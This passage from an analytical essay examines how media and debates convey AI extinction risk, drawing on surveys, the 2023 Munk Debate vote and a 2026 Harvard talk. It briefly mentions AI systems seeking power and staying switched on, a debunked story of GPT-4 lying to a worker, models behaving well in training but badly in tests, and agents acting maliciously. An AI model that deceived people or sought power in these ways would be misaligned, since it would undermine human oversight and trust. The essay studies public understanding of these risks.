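The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100, which covered a narrower set of outcomes. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) still rightly highlights the result, because much of the dispute was about how soon AI would become dangerous and whether people would have time to respond. A moderator who never mentions dates may therefore make two guests seem further apart than they are.

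Twenty-two people picked for their disagreement cannot represent all experts, and they made their forecasts before three years of rapid progress. Superforecasters built their reputation on events that happen within months or a few years, so their record may not show how well they can forecast the year 2100. But the participants had far more time and motivation than a television audience, and if they could not settle the question in two months, an hour on stage is unlikely to settle it. A broadcaster could more usefully ask each guest what they expect to see by 2030 and what would change their mind.

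### How AI risk differs from climate change and vaccines

| | Climate change | Vaccines | AI extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing warming | Nearly all medical scientists agree that the benefits outweigh the risks | Widely spread estimates, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023 |
| Measurement or forecast | Measured warming, plus forecasts of future damage | Measured benefits and side effects | Mostly a forecast of something that has never happened |
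| Who counts as an expert | Climate scientists | Doctors, immunologists and epidemiologists | Disputed: AI researchers, safety specialists, forecasters or critics of the industry |
| Money behind reassurance about the danger | Fossil fuel companies | Vaccine manufacturers | AI companies and investors that profit from fast development |
| Money behind warnings of the danger | Renewable energy companies | Lawyers who sue manufacturers, sellers of alternative remedies | Safety groups that rely on worried donors; critics add AI companies that gain publicity or favourable rules |
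| What could settle it | Temperature records and tests of physical theory | Trials and comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people | Tests of AI systems and years of experience could narrow it, but a catastrophe would settle it too late |

Unusually, critics accuse the same AI companies of profiting from both reassurance and alarm. Financial interests are a reason to check a claim, but here they do not show which side to believe. Coxon gave up a job at one of these companies, and the safety groups that amplify such warnings have donors of their own. Tristan Harris appears in the documentary as a voice between the camps. Weiss-Blatt notes that the Center for Humane Technology, which he co-founded, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging on extinction risk. A presenter should mention such interests for every guest who has them.

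Broadcasters should prepare the host, which was also the main lesson of the Lawson interview. On *Newsnight*, Derbyshire could have said, "Most researchers in a 2023 survey gave a lower figure, even without a ten-year limit. What do you know that they don't?" A guest who calls the warnings a hoax should have to explain why more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%.

False balance is still possible on points where experts agree. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hubinger agreed that the present risk was low. A journalist who reports his 10% figure without that qualification may lead people to fear the chatbots they already use. But Axios also describes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so a broadcaster can't rely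 on a statement about current systems for as long as it can rely on a temperature record.

Of the lessons from climate coverage, leaving out the minority most clearly fails for AI. A producer would first have to decide whether the minority was Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of disaster, or the researchers who put the risk at zero. The break-even calculation supported including a second speaker. With a third, a producer could include someone near the middle, who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but worth serious effort to prevent.

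Technique rebuttal, which means pointing out the misleading tactic behind an argument, needs care too. In arguments about AI, each side can accuse the other of impossible expectations, like the demand for a 100% safe vaccine. One side asks developers to prove that their systems will never cause a catastrophe, while the other wants proof of a catastrophe before anyone acts. Identifying the tactic doesn't settle how much risk people should accept, because that depends on values as well as evidence.

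### A two-sentence statement for broadcasters

A presenter could read out the following weight-of-evidence statement in under half a minute:

In a 2023 survey, at least half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5% or less, while about four in ten put it at 10% or more. Only 15% of invited researchers took part, AI has advanced greatly since then, and nobody yet knows whose estimate is right.

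People who warn of extinction would object that it opens with the reassuring half and leaves out the mean of 16.2%. They would add that 5% is an enormous risk when everyone's life is at stake, and that the survey predates the developments that alarmed Coxon and his colleagues. Some would give more weight to safety researchers because they have studied the problem most closely.

Sceptics would say that the statement lends scientific authority to guesses, because skill at building AI does not make someone good at predicting extinction. They would also point out that it leaves out the superforecasters' estimate of 0.12%. Ball would question why people from the field should set the terms of the debate at all. Lennard would probably object that the presenter spent half a minute on a hypothetical disaster and no time on what AI companies are already doing.

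The sceptics' objection to the numbers is serious, but saying only that "experts disagree" would be worse than reporting them. That phrase could describe the survey's results, but it could equally describe an even split between experts who are certain of extinction and experts who dismiss the risk. The objection about the superforecasters is easier to answer, because a longer report could give their figure separately and explain who they are. Adding the mean would help only if the presenter also had time to explain why it is three times the median.

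The order of the groups in the first sentence could still affect how people interpret it. A broadcaster could test this by mentioning the 10% group first to a randomly chosen half of an audience, and should then ask everyone what they think researchers believe and how worried they are. Most experiments on weight-of-evidence statements used topics on which experts largely agreed, so they don't show whether people can remember a spread of opinion or remember only the number that suits them.

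## A stage debate with an audience vote: the 2023 Munk Debate on AI

Organisers of stage debates ask the audience to vote, and the result becomes the headline. They seldom test what people remember or how well they understood the experts. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a vote on AI extinction risk in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

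Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark supported the motion. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed the motion. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton, so the audience could not use the award to choose between the two sides.

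### The vote and its failure

Tegmark spoke first, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell. Each had six minutes to open and three to reply. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, then led about 40 minutes of open discussion before the closing statements. The side that gains more of the vote during the debate wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

Before the speeches, 67% of voters supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Griffiths also asked whether they might change their minds, and 92% said yes. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that he thought this might be a record for the series. Few people like to call themselves closed-minded, so the answer is weak evidence of how many would actually switch.

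The voting system failed at the end of the debate. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-written summary of the recording, Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the debate a draw for now, and promised to email ticket buyers a ballot within 24 hours.

Accounts of the final result differ. Von Wendt reports 61% for and 39% against, but a reader of his post later copied a tally of 64% to 36% and a 4-point gain for the opponents from the organiser's website. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also reports a 4-point gain. The organiser's results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now lists a 3-point swing and a win for the opponents.

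The drop in support can be correctly given as either three or four points, depending on rounding. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the change was 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded shares of 67% and 64% are 3 points apart. The 61% figure fits neither drop, so the organiser's tally is better to use.

### What a three-point swing can prove

A news item that Munk Debates (2023) posted the following week said that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3% is only the net shift. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched. Out of every 100 people, the total would be 3 if three supporters became opponents and nobody switched the other way, and 69 if all 33 opponents became supporters while 36 supporters became opponents.

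People can also switch without anyone having persuaded them. Suppose one voter in ten on each side switches at random. Support for the motion would then be

$$0.67 \times 0.9 + 0.33 \times 0.1 = 0.636$$

Among 1,000 voters, 67 would leave the majority and only 33 would join it. The result of 63.6% rounds to the organiser's 64%. In general, if a share *s* of each camp switches at random, a majority of *p* falls by

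$$s(2p - 1)$$

If one in ten voters on each side switches, a side that starts at 50% has no net loss, one that starts at 67% loses 3.4 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 8 points. The swing rule therefore favors whichever side starts with less support.

This calculation assumes that more people guessed in the second vote than in the first. If the same 20% of the audience tossed a coin each time, about 10% of voters would switch, but roughly equal numbers would go each way, so the expected result would stay the same. Guessing would lower support only if something between the votes left previously settled people guessing. A debate could easily do that, since the audience has just heard eminent researchers contradict one another for more than an hour. But becoming unsure is different from being convinced that AI is safe, and is closer to what happened to the mock jurors who heard opposing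 experts and ended up doubting both.

Missing ballots could have produced the same swing with no switching at all. Suppose that 1,000 people voted in the hall and nobody changed their mind, but 35% of the 670 supporters and 40% of the 330 opponents returned the emailed ballot. The final share in favour would be

$$\frac{0.35 \times 670}{0.35 \times 670 + 0.40 \times 330} \approx 0.64$$

So the opponents could have won because they were slightly more willing to answer the emailed ballot. The ballot may also have missed people whose tickets someone else had bought, and voters had time to discuss the debate or read other people's opinions of it before responding.

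Even a random sample of 300 ballots from a much larger audience would have had a margin of error of about 5 points around 64%. Von Wendt also counted the raised hands of people seated behind the stage, who are visible in the video, and found nearly a tie. But nobody knows how those people had voted at the start, so his count cannot show whether they changed their minds.

In another debate on AI, the result depended on which audience voted. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59% of the live audience supported a motion sceptical of AI at the end, 30% opposed it and 11% were undecided. In the online poll, 60% opposed the motion and 40%, or 57 people, supported it. That implies only about 140 online votes, but the gap is still too wide to be explained by chance. The online voters may have started with different opinions, or the speakers may have been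 more persuasive in person. We can't tell which from the final percentages alone.

In Toronto, most people who returned a ballot still supported the motion after hearing two well-known researchers, LeCun and Mitchell, argue against it. The result can establish little more than that. The small swing is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone, and no evidence that they had the better case.

Numbered ballots would have revealed much more, because the organisers could have matched each person's two votes. Suppose 1,000 people had voted twice and support had fallen by exactly 3 points. That fall could mean that 30 people had left the majority and nobody had joined it, in which case chance would be a very unlikely explanation. It could also mean that 130 had left and 100 had joined, a result that would only just meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

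### Where the speakers talked past each other

Griffiths interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making jet engines reliable. He said developers would not build AI if they found they could not make it safe. He made much the same case on stage, and Bengio replied that anyone who proposes solutions must think "there is a problem that needs to be fixed" (quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong).

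Bengio and LeCun could have been describing the same situation. Flying is very safe today because engineers spent decades dealing with its dangers. Bengio was talking about the danger of AI before anyone does that work, and LeCun about the danger he expected to remain afterwards. A listener could have agreed with both and still not known how to vote.

LeCun and Tegmark did disagree about whether ordinary engineering would work. LeCun expected developers to start with a system about as intelligent as a mouse, test it, and make it smarter only once it behaved properly. Tegmark thought trial and error suited weaker technologies but not superhuman AI, where the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. More time on this point would have helped the audience. Griffiths could have asked LeCun which test result should make a company stop, and Tegmark why he expected earlier tests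 to miss the danger.

The speakers also made claims about probability that didn't conflict. Tegmark said, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," while LeCun called it "negligible", and a risk can be both. LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to the discussion under von Wendt's post. Yet von Wendt's summary gives Tegmark's own estimate of the AI risk as more than 10%, at least ten million times higher. Tegmark argued for "not zero", which was much easier to defend than what he believed, and the audience heard less about why he and LeCun were so far apart.

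Von Wendt agreed with Bengio and had watched the debate closely enough to summarise all four positions, but he first reported that Bengio had put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in a comment, saying that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. People who heard the figure once in a concert hall could easily have made the same mistake.

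Both sides also claimed to be defending science against people who ignore it. According to Video Highlight, Mitchell compared calls to restrict AI with stopping vaccines over unfounded fears. Bengio mentioned fossil fuel companies that had hidden the damage they caused, and Tegmark complained of "risk denialism" in his interview. These comparisons encourage the audience to treat one side as cranks, but the researchers surveyed that autumn were far too divided on the main question for either comparison to fit.

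### The case against the motion

Mitchell argued that fears of human extinction rested on speculation. People had also predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and had been wrong. She thought that news reports made current systems sound more independent than they were. According to one widely repeated story, GPT-4 had hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors, and had lied to him about why. Mitchell looked into it and told The Hub that a person had guided the model with prompts and typed everything in, and that the model could not access the web. An opponent can add this kind of checking to a debate, since few people in an audience would do it themselves.

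Mitchell also disputed the idea that a machine might destroy humanity by misunderstanding an order, arguing that a system clever enough to outwit everyone would surely understand that a request to fix climate change does not include killing people. One reader of von Wendt's post thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the obvious reply that such a system might understand what people want and not care. Mitchell's argument works well against stories about machines that take instructions too literally, but not against the possibility of a machine that has other goals.

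Mitchell considered deliberate misuse the only plausible danger, but she argued that attackers can already find information about weapons online, and that society's many protective layers of institutions and technology would make a successful attack on all of humanity extremely unlikely. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI would change this by giving attackers abilities that nobody has today. The two sides disagreed partly about how well existing defences would work against an attacker smarter than the defenders, and past attacks provide little evidence on that.

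LeCun, by contrast, thought that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, but he denied that such machines would want power. Chimpanzees and baboons compete for dominance because they evolved in hierarchical groups, he said, whereas orangutans are also intelligent and have no such desire. Bengio answered that an AI system would not need a desire for power to seek it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and controls its surroundings. The orangutan example shows that intelligence can exist without ambition, but it doesn't show that engineers know how to build an intelligent machine without ambition.

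LeCun conceded that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if they reached human-level intelligence. He was not worried, because he thought they lacked essential components and would be replaced within five years by more controllable designs. That period ends in June 2028, and as of late 2026 the leading companies still build on language models. If they continue, his case will depend on those models never reaching human level.

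Neither side explained in much detail how a catastrophe would happen or how developers would prevent it. Tegmark described three routes: a system might pursue goals that conflict with human ones, someone might use it to kill people, or companies and armies might hand over control to avoid losing to rivals that did. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who reviewed the debate in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, objected that he never gave a credible mechanism for extinction. The objection is fair, because each route left out most of the steps. LeCun's reassurance had a similar gap, since he told The Hub that he had not yet built the safer design he proposed and did not know whether it would work.

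### Did the wording of the motion cause the confusion?

Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately chosen the word "existential" because it set "a high bar". By his definition, civilisation would have to end or be damaged so badly that it could never recover its previous progress. But the motion did not specify how likely this had to be or by when. Mitchell mostly argued about the foreseeable future, while Bengio said he would worry about superhuman AI whether it was three years away or thirty.

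The table compares the Toronto motion with three alternatives. The podcast motion is paraphrased from an earlier Munk debate between Mitchell and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. The motion about slowing research is a proposal from *Munk Debate on AI*, and the last is an invented example.

| Motion | What someone who votes against it might believe |
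|---|---|
| AI research and development poses an existential threat | The risk is tiny, or distant, or real but preventable |
| Trying to build true AI is among the gravest existential dangers we face today | AI is dangerous, but other dangers are greater or more urgent |
| We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity | The risk is small, or it is large but slowing down would not help |
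| AI has at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100 | The chance is below 5% |

A motion about policy would have produced a clearer disagreement in Toronto, since LeCun wanted companies to publish their AI systems openly and Tegmark wanted a pause. But votes on policy also depend on what people value. Someone who wanted to protect jobs could vote to slow AI research, and the organisers would count this as a vote for the side that fears extinction.

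The motion with a number and a date is the clearest, but it would make a dull debate, and few people can say whether a risk is nearer to 3% or 7%. The ballot question can differ from the motion, so the speakers could debate something short and lively while the audience records a probability before and after the debate. The organiser could then report how many people raised their estimates, how many lowered them and by how much.

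Another problem with a yes-or-no motion is that it can put debaters who disagree with each other on the same side. Mitchell and LeCun both argued against the motion, but she thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about, while he thought people would build it and keep it under control. If he was right about how capable AI would become, her main argument failed. A voter who agreed with only one of them still had to vote for the side they shared.

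Better wording would not have removed every misunderstanding. Russell and Mitchell debated a different motion and still spent much of their time on what "intelligence" means. Shapira (2026), who hosts the series Doom Debates, had a similar problem at a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, when he defended the claim that "godlike" superintelligence "is coming soon". His first challenger did not expect it before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon, so they had been disagreeing about the meaning of "soon". When a later challenger asked him to define the word, he suggested ten years but said he would still call 2050 "pretty soon".

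Shapira's audience also voted, but on who should speak. When half of them raised a flag, a new challenger took over. Shapira told the challengers not to take the flags personally, since some probably expressed dislike of his own answers. A flag could mean that the challenger was wrong, that Shapira was wrong or that the listener was bored, much as a single vote in Toronto could reflect several different beliefs.

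### What goes with winning an Oxford-style debate

In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed transcripts of 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, which uses the same voting rule. They identified words typical of each side's opening statements, then tracked who used them in the discussion that followed. Winning sides tended to take up their opponents' points, while losing sides were more likely to keep promoting their own.

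This pattern does not prove that engaging with an opponent wins votes. A side with a strong case may find it easier to discuss the other side's arguments, and a struggling side may fall back on its prepared points. But if engagement does win votes, that is encouraging, because audiences learn more when speakers answer each other.

Von Wendt drew advice from the Toronto debate for people who worry about AI. He thought Bengio and Tegmark should have directly answered familiar arguments, such as Mitchell's point that people have always feared new technology, and Zhang and colleagues' results support this. He also suggested setting out a framework at the start and returning to it whenever the opponents disagreed, which is closer to what losing sides did in their study.

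He also suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. He suspected that Mitchell's outright dismissal had made LeCun look moderate, and that a similar contrast could help Bengio. This might win votes, but it would give the audience a less accurate picture of what most researchers think. Von Wendt also believed that Mitchell's dismissive tone had hurt her reputation, while one of his readers thought she had come across as confident. The Erfurt experiments on hostility suggest that both could be partly right, since rude speakers seemed less competent but were still almost as persuasive.

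A speaker's success also depends on what the audience has already heard. One reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but already knew and accepted those points and so moved towards Bengio. A swing can therefore favour the side whose arguments are new to the audience, even if listeners think the other side argued better.

Language models can now match experienced debaters in this format, at least in writing. In 2019 a San Francisco audience judged that the debating champion Harish Natarajan narrowly beat IBM's Project Debater (Fortune, 2019). In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's language model Llama 3.1 in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it without being told who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average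 score.

Raters generally gave the model higher marks than the humans for presentation, including clarity and confidence, but similar marks on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether human or machine. That side may have persuaded them, or they may have picked it because they were already starting to agree with it. The study did not test whether the side they picked was right.

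An organiser could test how much of a swing in votes is due to the speakers. The same four people could debate the motion twice, in front of two randomly chosen halves of an audience, and swap sides for the second debate. If LeCun and Mitchell gained votes both times, the most likely reason would be their skill as speakers. If the side opposing the motion gained votes both times, whoever argued it, the arguments would explain more of the swing. Well-known researchers would probably refuse to argue against their own beliefs in public, but experienced debaters routinely do so, and a language model could argue both sides in the same style.

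## One speaker and a moderator with prepared objections: a 2026 Harvard event on AI risk

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 and matched each person's two responses, so they know how many people moved in each direction. The Munk organisers announced totals without matching individual votes. Unlike the Munk debate, the Harvard talk had only one guest, Soares, and the moderator supplied the objections.

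Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

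The first 13 minutes were an expert monologue, and many people now hear about AI extinction risk from a single speaker without anything like the 35 minutes that followed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. By comparison, about 180 people came to the Harvard event.

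### What the audience answered

The survey repeated a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

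The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Estimates shifted most among the people who were least familiar with the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
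| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before, and also moved up.

People also became more confident in their estimates, with 31 reporting more confidence after the event and seven reporting less. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among people who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for everyone. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards, 96% agreed.

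Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, three times the rise in the mean. The gap arises because the estimates were recorded as ranges. The median can only move from one range's midpoint to the next, so if the person in the middle of the audience switches from "40–60%" to "60–80%", the median rises by 20 points even if most people's estimates stay the same. The ranges also distort the mean, though less severely, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point change while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

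### How much the survey can show

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. If each of the 35 people who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 29 to 6 would be very rare. Kestin and Soares express this as a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis is a fair coin, and the other is a coin biased to match the result exactly:

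$$\frac{(29/35)^{29} \times (6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}} \approx 3{,}734$$

The ratio somewhat overstates the case for the biased coin, because the coin's bias was chosen after the data were seen. But the main limitation is that the coin comparison doesn't account for people's motives. The ratio would be just as large if people had raised their answers out of politeness to a speaker who was still in the room.

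The survey had no control group, so several such explanations remain possible. Regression to the mean is a weak one, because it should not raise the average of a whole audience not selected for low scores. Social pressure is harder to dismiss. Kestin and Soares mention it and point out that the answers were anonymous, but anonymity only reduces the pressure.

Forty people filled in only the first survey and 24 only the second. If people who disliked the talk were less willing to answer again at the end, the 89 matched answers exaggerate the rise.

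Both authors took part in the event, Soares as the speaker and Kestin as the moderator. They publish the counts and list most of the weaknesses, so readers can check the arithmetic. Their involvement is more of a concern when they interpret the numbers. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. An audience misled by a good speaker would show the same pattern. In the laboratory, a single adviser made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

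The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Its average estimate at the start was about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Part of that gap may come from the added assumption about companies, from more than two years of progress in AI, or from the answer choices, five of which were above 20%. The event moved the audience further from the researchers' figures. That does not make the audience wrong, but Kestin and Soares never asked people what they thought researchers believed, so nobody can tell whether the audience left with a better or worse idea of expert opinion.

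### The ten experts

None of the ten self-described experts moved up. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections Kestin raised, such as the one about language models. If reliable, this finding would be important because it would mean the talk persuaded only people who could not see its flaws.

Ten people are too few to show that. In the group with "a great deal" of familiarity, 22% moved up. If experts moved up at the same rate, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so ($0.78^{10} \approx 0.08$). Two experts moved down, but if moves in either direction were equally likely, two people would move in the same direction half the time.

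The experts may also have kept their estimates for the simpler reason that they had probably heard Soares's arguments before. Even a good argument should not change the estimate of someone who has already taken it into account. The experts were not sceptics to begin with, since their first estimates did not differ noticeably from those of people less familiar with the topic. Their unchanged estimates therefore do not show that they rejected his case.

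The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, which weakens the comparison between newcomers and everyone else. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments may have decided they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone who heard nothing new may have chosen "a great deal". If so, whether people were persuaded partly determined which group they put themselves in. Asking before the event would have prevented this.

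### Which part changed people's minds?

Everyone in the hall heard the talk, the objections and the audience's questions, so a survey at the beginning and the end can't separate their effects. The average rose by about 6 points, but the talk might have raised it by 12 and the objections lowered it by 6, or the talk might have had little effect until Soares answered the objections.

An experimenter could separate the parts by filming the event, editing it into different versions and randomly assigning viewers to them. *Just the Facts* (2026) follows this approach with conversations in which a chatbot tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The researchers began with a close copy of an earlier successful experiment and then changed one feature at a time. Some people knew in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, some received a single message instead of a conversation,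 and a control group chatted about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs. A Harvard version could use these comparisons:

| To measure the effect of | Some viewers see | Others see |
|---|---|---|
| The talk | Soares's talk | A talk on another science topic |
| The objections and answers | The talk, then Kestin's objections and Soares's answers | The talk, then an equally long conversation with no objections |
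| Soares's answers | The talk, then the objections and answers | The talk, then the objections without answers |
| The audience's questions | The whole event | The event without the questions |

The experiment would need many more people than attended in March. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 6.4-point difference (about 0.26 standard deviations) would require about 240 people per group. A difference half as large is more realistic for a single part of the evening, and detecting it would take about 960 people per group.

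The most informative addition would be a second session in which Kestin put equally strong objections to a researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely, in front of another randomly chosen audience. If that audience's estimates of the risk fell as much as those of Soares's audience rose, and both audiences became more confident, the format would simply be moving people towards the view of whoever was on stage.

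Organisers with only one evening could still estimate when opinion moved by polling a random third of the audience after the talk, another third after the conversation and the rest at the end. With 180 people, the estimates would be rough.

### Why answering an objection persuades

Kestin's questions made the event fairer to people who disagree with Soares, and may also have made it more persuasive. Suppose a speaker argues that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody chose. In a *one-sided message*, the speaker ignores the objection that a model trained on human writing may absorb human values. In a *two-sided message*, the speaker mentions the objection and either refutes it or leaves it unanswered.

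*Testing a model of message sidedness* compared three ways of handling an objection across 17 messages. Refuting the objection persuaded people most, ignoring it came second, and mentioning it without an answer came last. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes a larger review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, covering 107 studies and 20,111 participants. Two-sided messages were also more persuasive than one-sided ones in that review, as long as the speaker refuted the opposing view.

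One likely reason is that listeners often know the objection already. If the speaker skips it, they may suspect it has no answer and trust the rest of the talk less. A speaker who raises it seems fairer and better informed, and a decent answer removes a reason to disagree. But raising the objection without answering it creates a new doubt for listeners who had not thought of it.

The advantage is small, though. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader can make, including this one. The average differences were small, and no choice worked reliably, even under the conditions where it was supposed to work. Kestin's objections might therefore have added a point or two to the rise in Cambridge, or nothing.

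A poll on AI risk gives weaker evidence for the same ranking of unanswered objections. In 2024, AI Impacts showed Americans short arguments that advanced AI threatens humanity and asked them to estimate the danger before and after. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the first round listed counterarguments under each argument, without replies. In that round, twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve did not change them. In the main round of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

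The poll, which AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy", compared separate rounds, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed to the changes in estimates. One result suggests that much of the movement was noise. The researchers included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which is no reason to expect extinction. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People also gave much lower estimates when they picked from ranges that included "under 1%" and "1–5%" than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Harvard's lowest choice was "under 5%", so its ranges may have made high answers seem more normal.

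### Why persuasion is not better judgment

Research on two-sided messages measures how far people move towards the speaker's position, not whether the speaker is right, and a skilled advocate can also use refutation to defend a false claim. The speaker normally picks which objections to mention, so the audience may hear a weak one refuted and assume that the strong ones would fail too.

Kestin partly addressed this problem by asking other people for objections and choosing which ones to raise. But Soares still had an advantage he would not have had in a debate, because nobody on stage was there to defend the objections after he answered them.

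What listeners conclude from the objection about language models can depend on how far the exchange continues. The usual answer is that a system may understand human goals well and still not share them. A critic could reply that today's models are trained to act on human preferences as well as to understand them, and ask for evidence that this training will fail in more capable systems. Someone on Soares's side could then describe models that behaved well in training and badly in tests. Listeners who hear only the objection and the first answer will probably think the answer settled the matter. The later replies make it clear that the disagreement is about how training carries over to more capable systems, which experiments can partly address.

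A moderator can push the exchange that far, but must know both a critic's first objection and how the critic would reply to the speaker's answer. Kestin could have asked the colleagues who supplied the objections how they would respond to the likely answers. He could also have invited one of them to follow up from the audience.

People may be persuaded of something true without getting better at judging claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at recognising it. It also describes earlier research in which the chatbot's effect disappeared when it tried to persuade without counterevidence. This is encouraging because it suggests that people respond to facts and not just to being argued with. But in a dispute over AI extinction risk, a speaker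 can choose true facts that favour one side, and an audience with no lasting skill in judging them will depend on the next speaker to supply the facts left out.

An experimenter could test whether prepared objections improve judgment by adding a moderator like Kestin to some of the single-adviser sessions described earlier, in which the adviser argues for the false answer about half the time.

### Experiments on arguments about AI risk

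Larger experiments confirm that warnings about AI can change what people think within minutes, although the changes are usually small. All the experiments described here used written material, so they did not test the effect of Soares's delivery or of sitting among people who are nodding.

The largest set comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

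The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise is proportionally about half as large, and it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how researchers ask the question. The capability question was also ambiguous because it mixed what AI could do with what it is likely to do.

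Lennard and others complain that talk of apocalypse distracts people from what AI companies are already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in these experiments. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was close to significant after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments tested only what individuals said after a few headlines, so they cannot show whether months of coverage would shift the attention of journalists or legislators.

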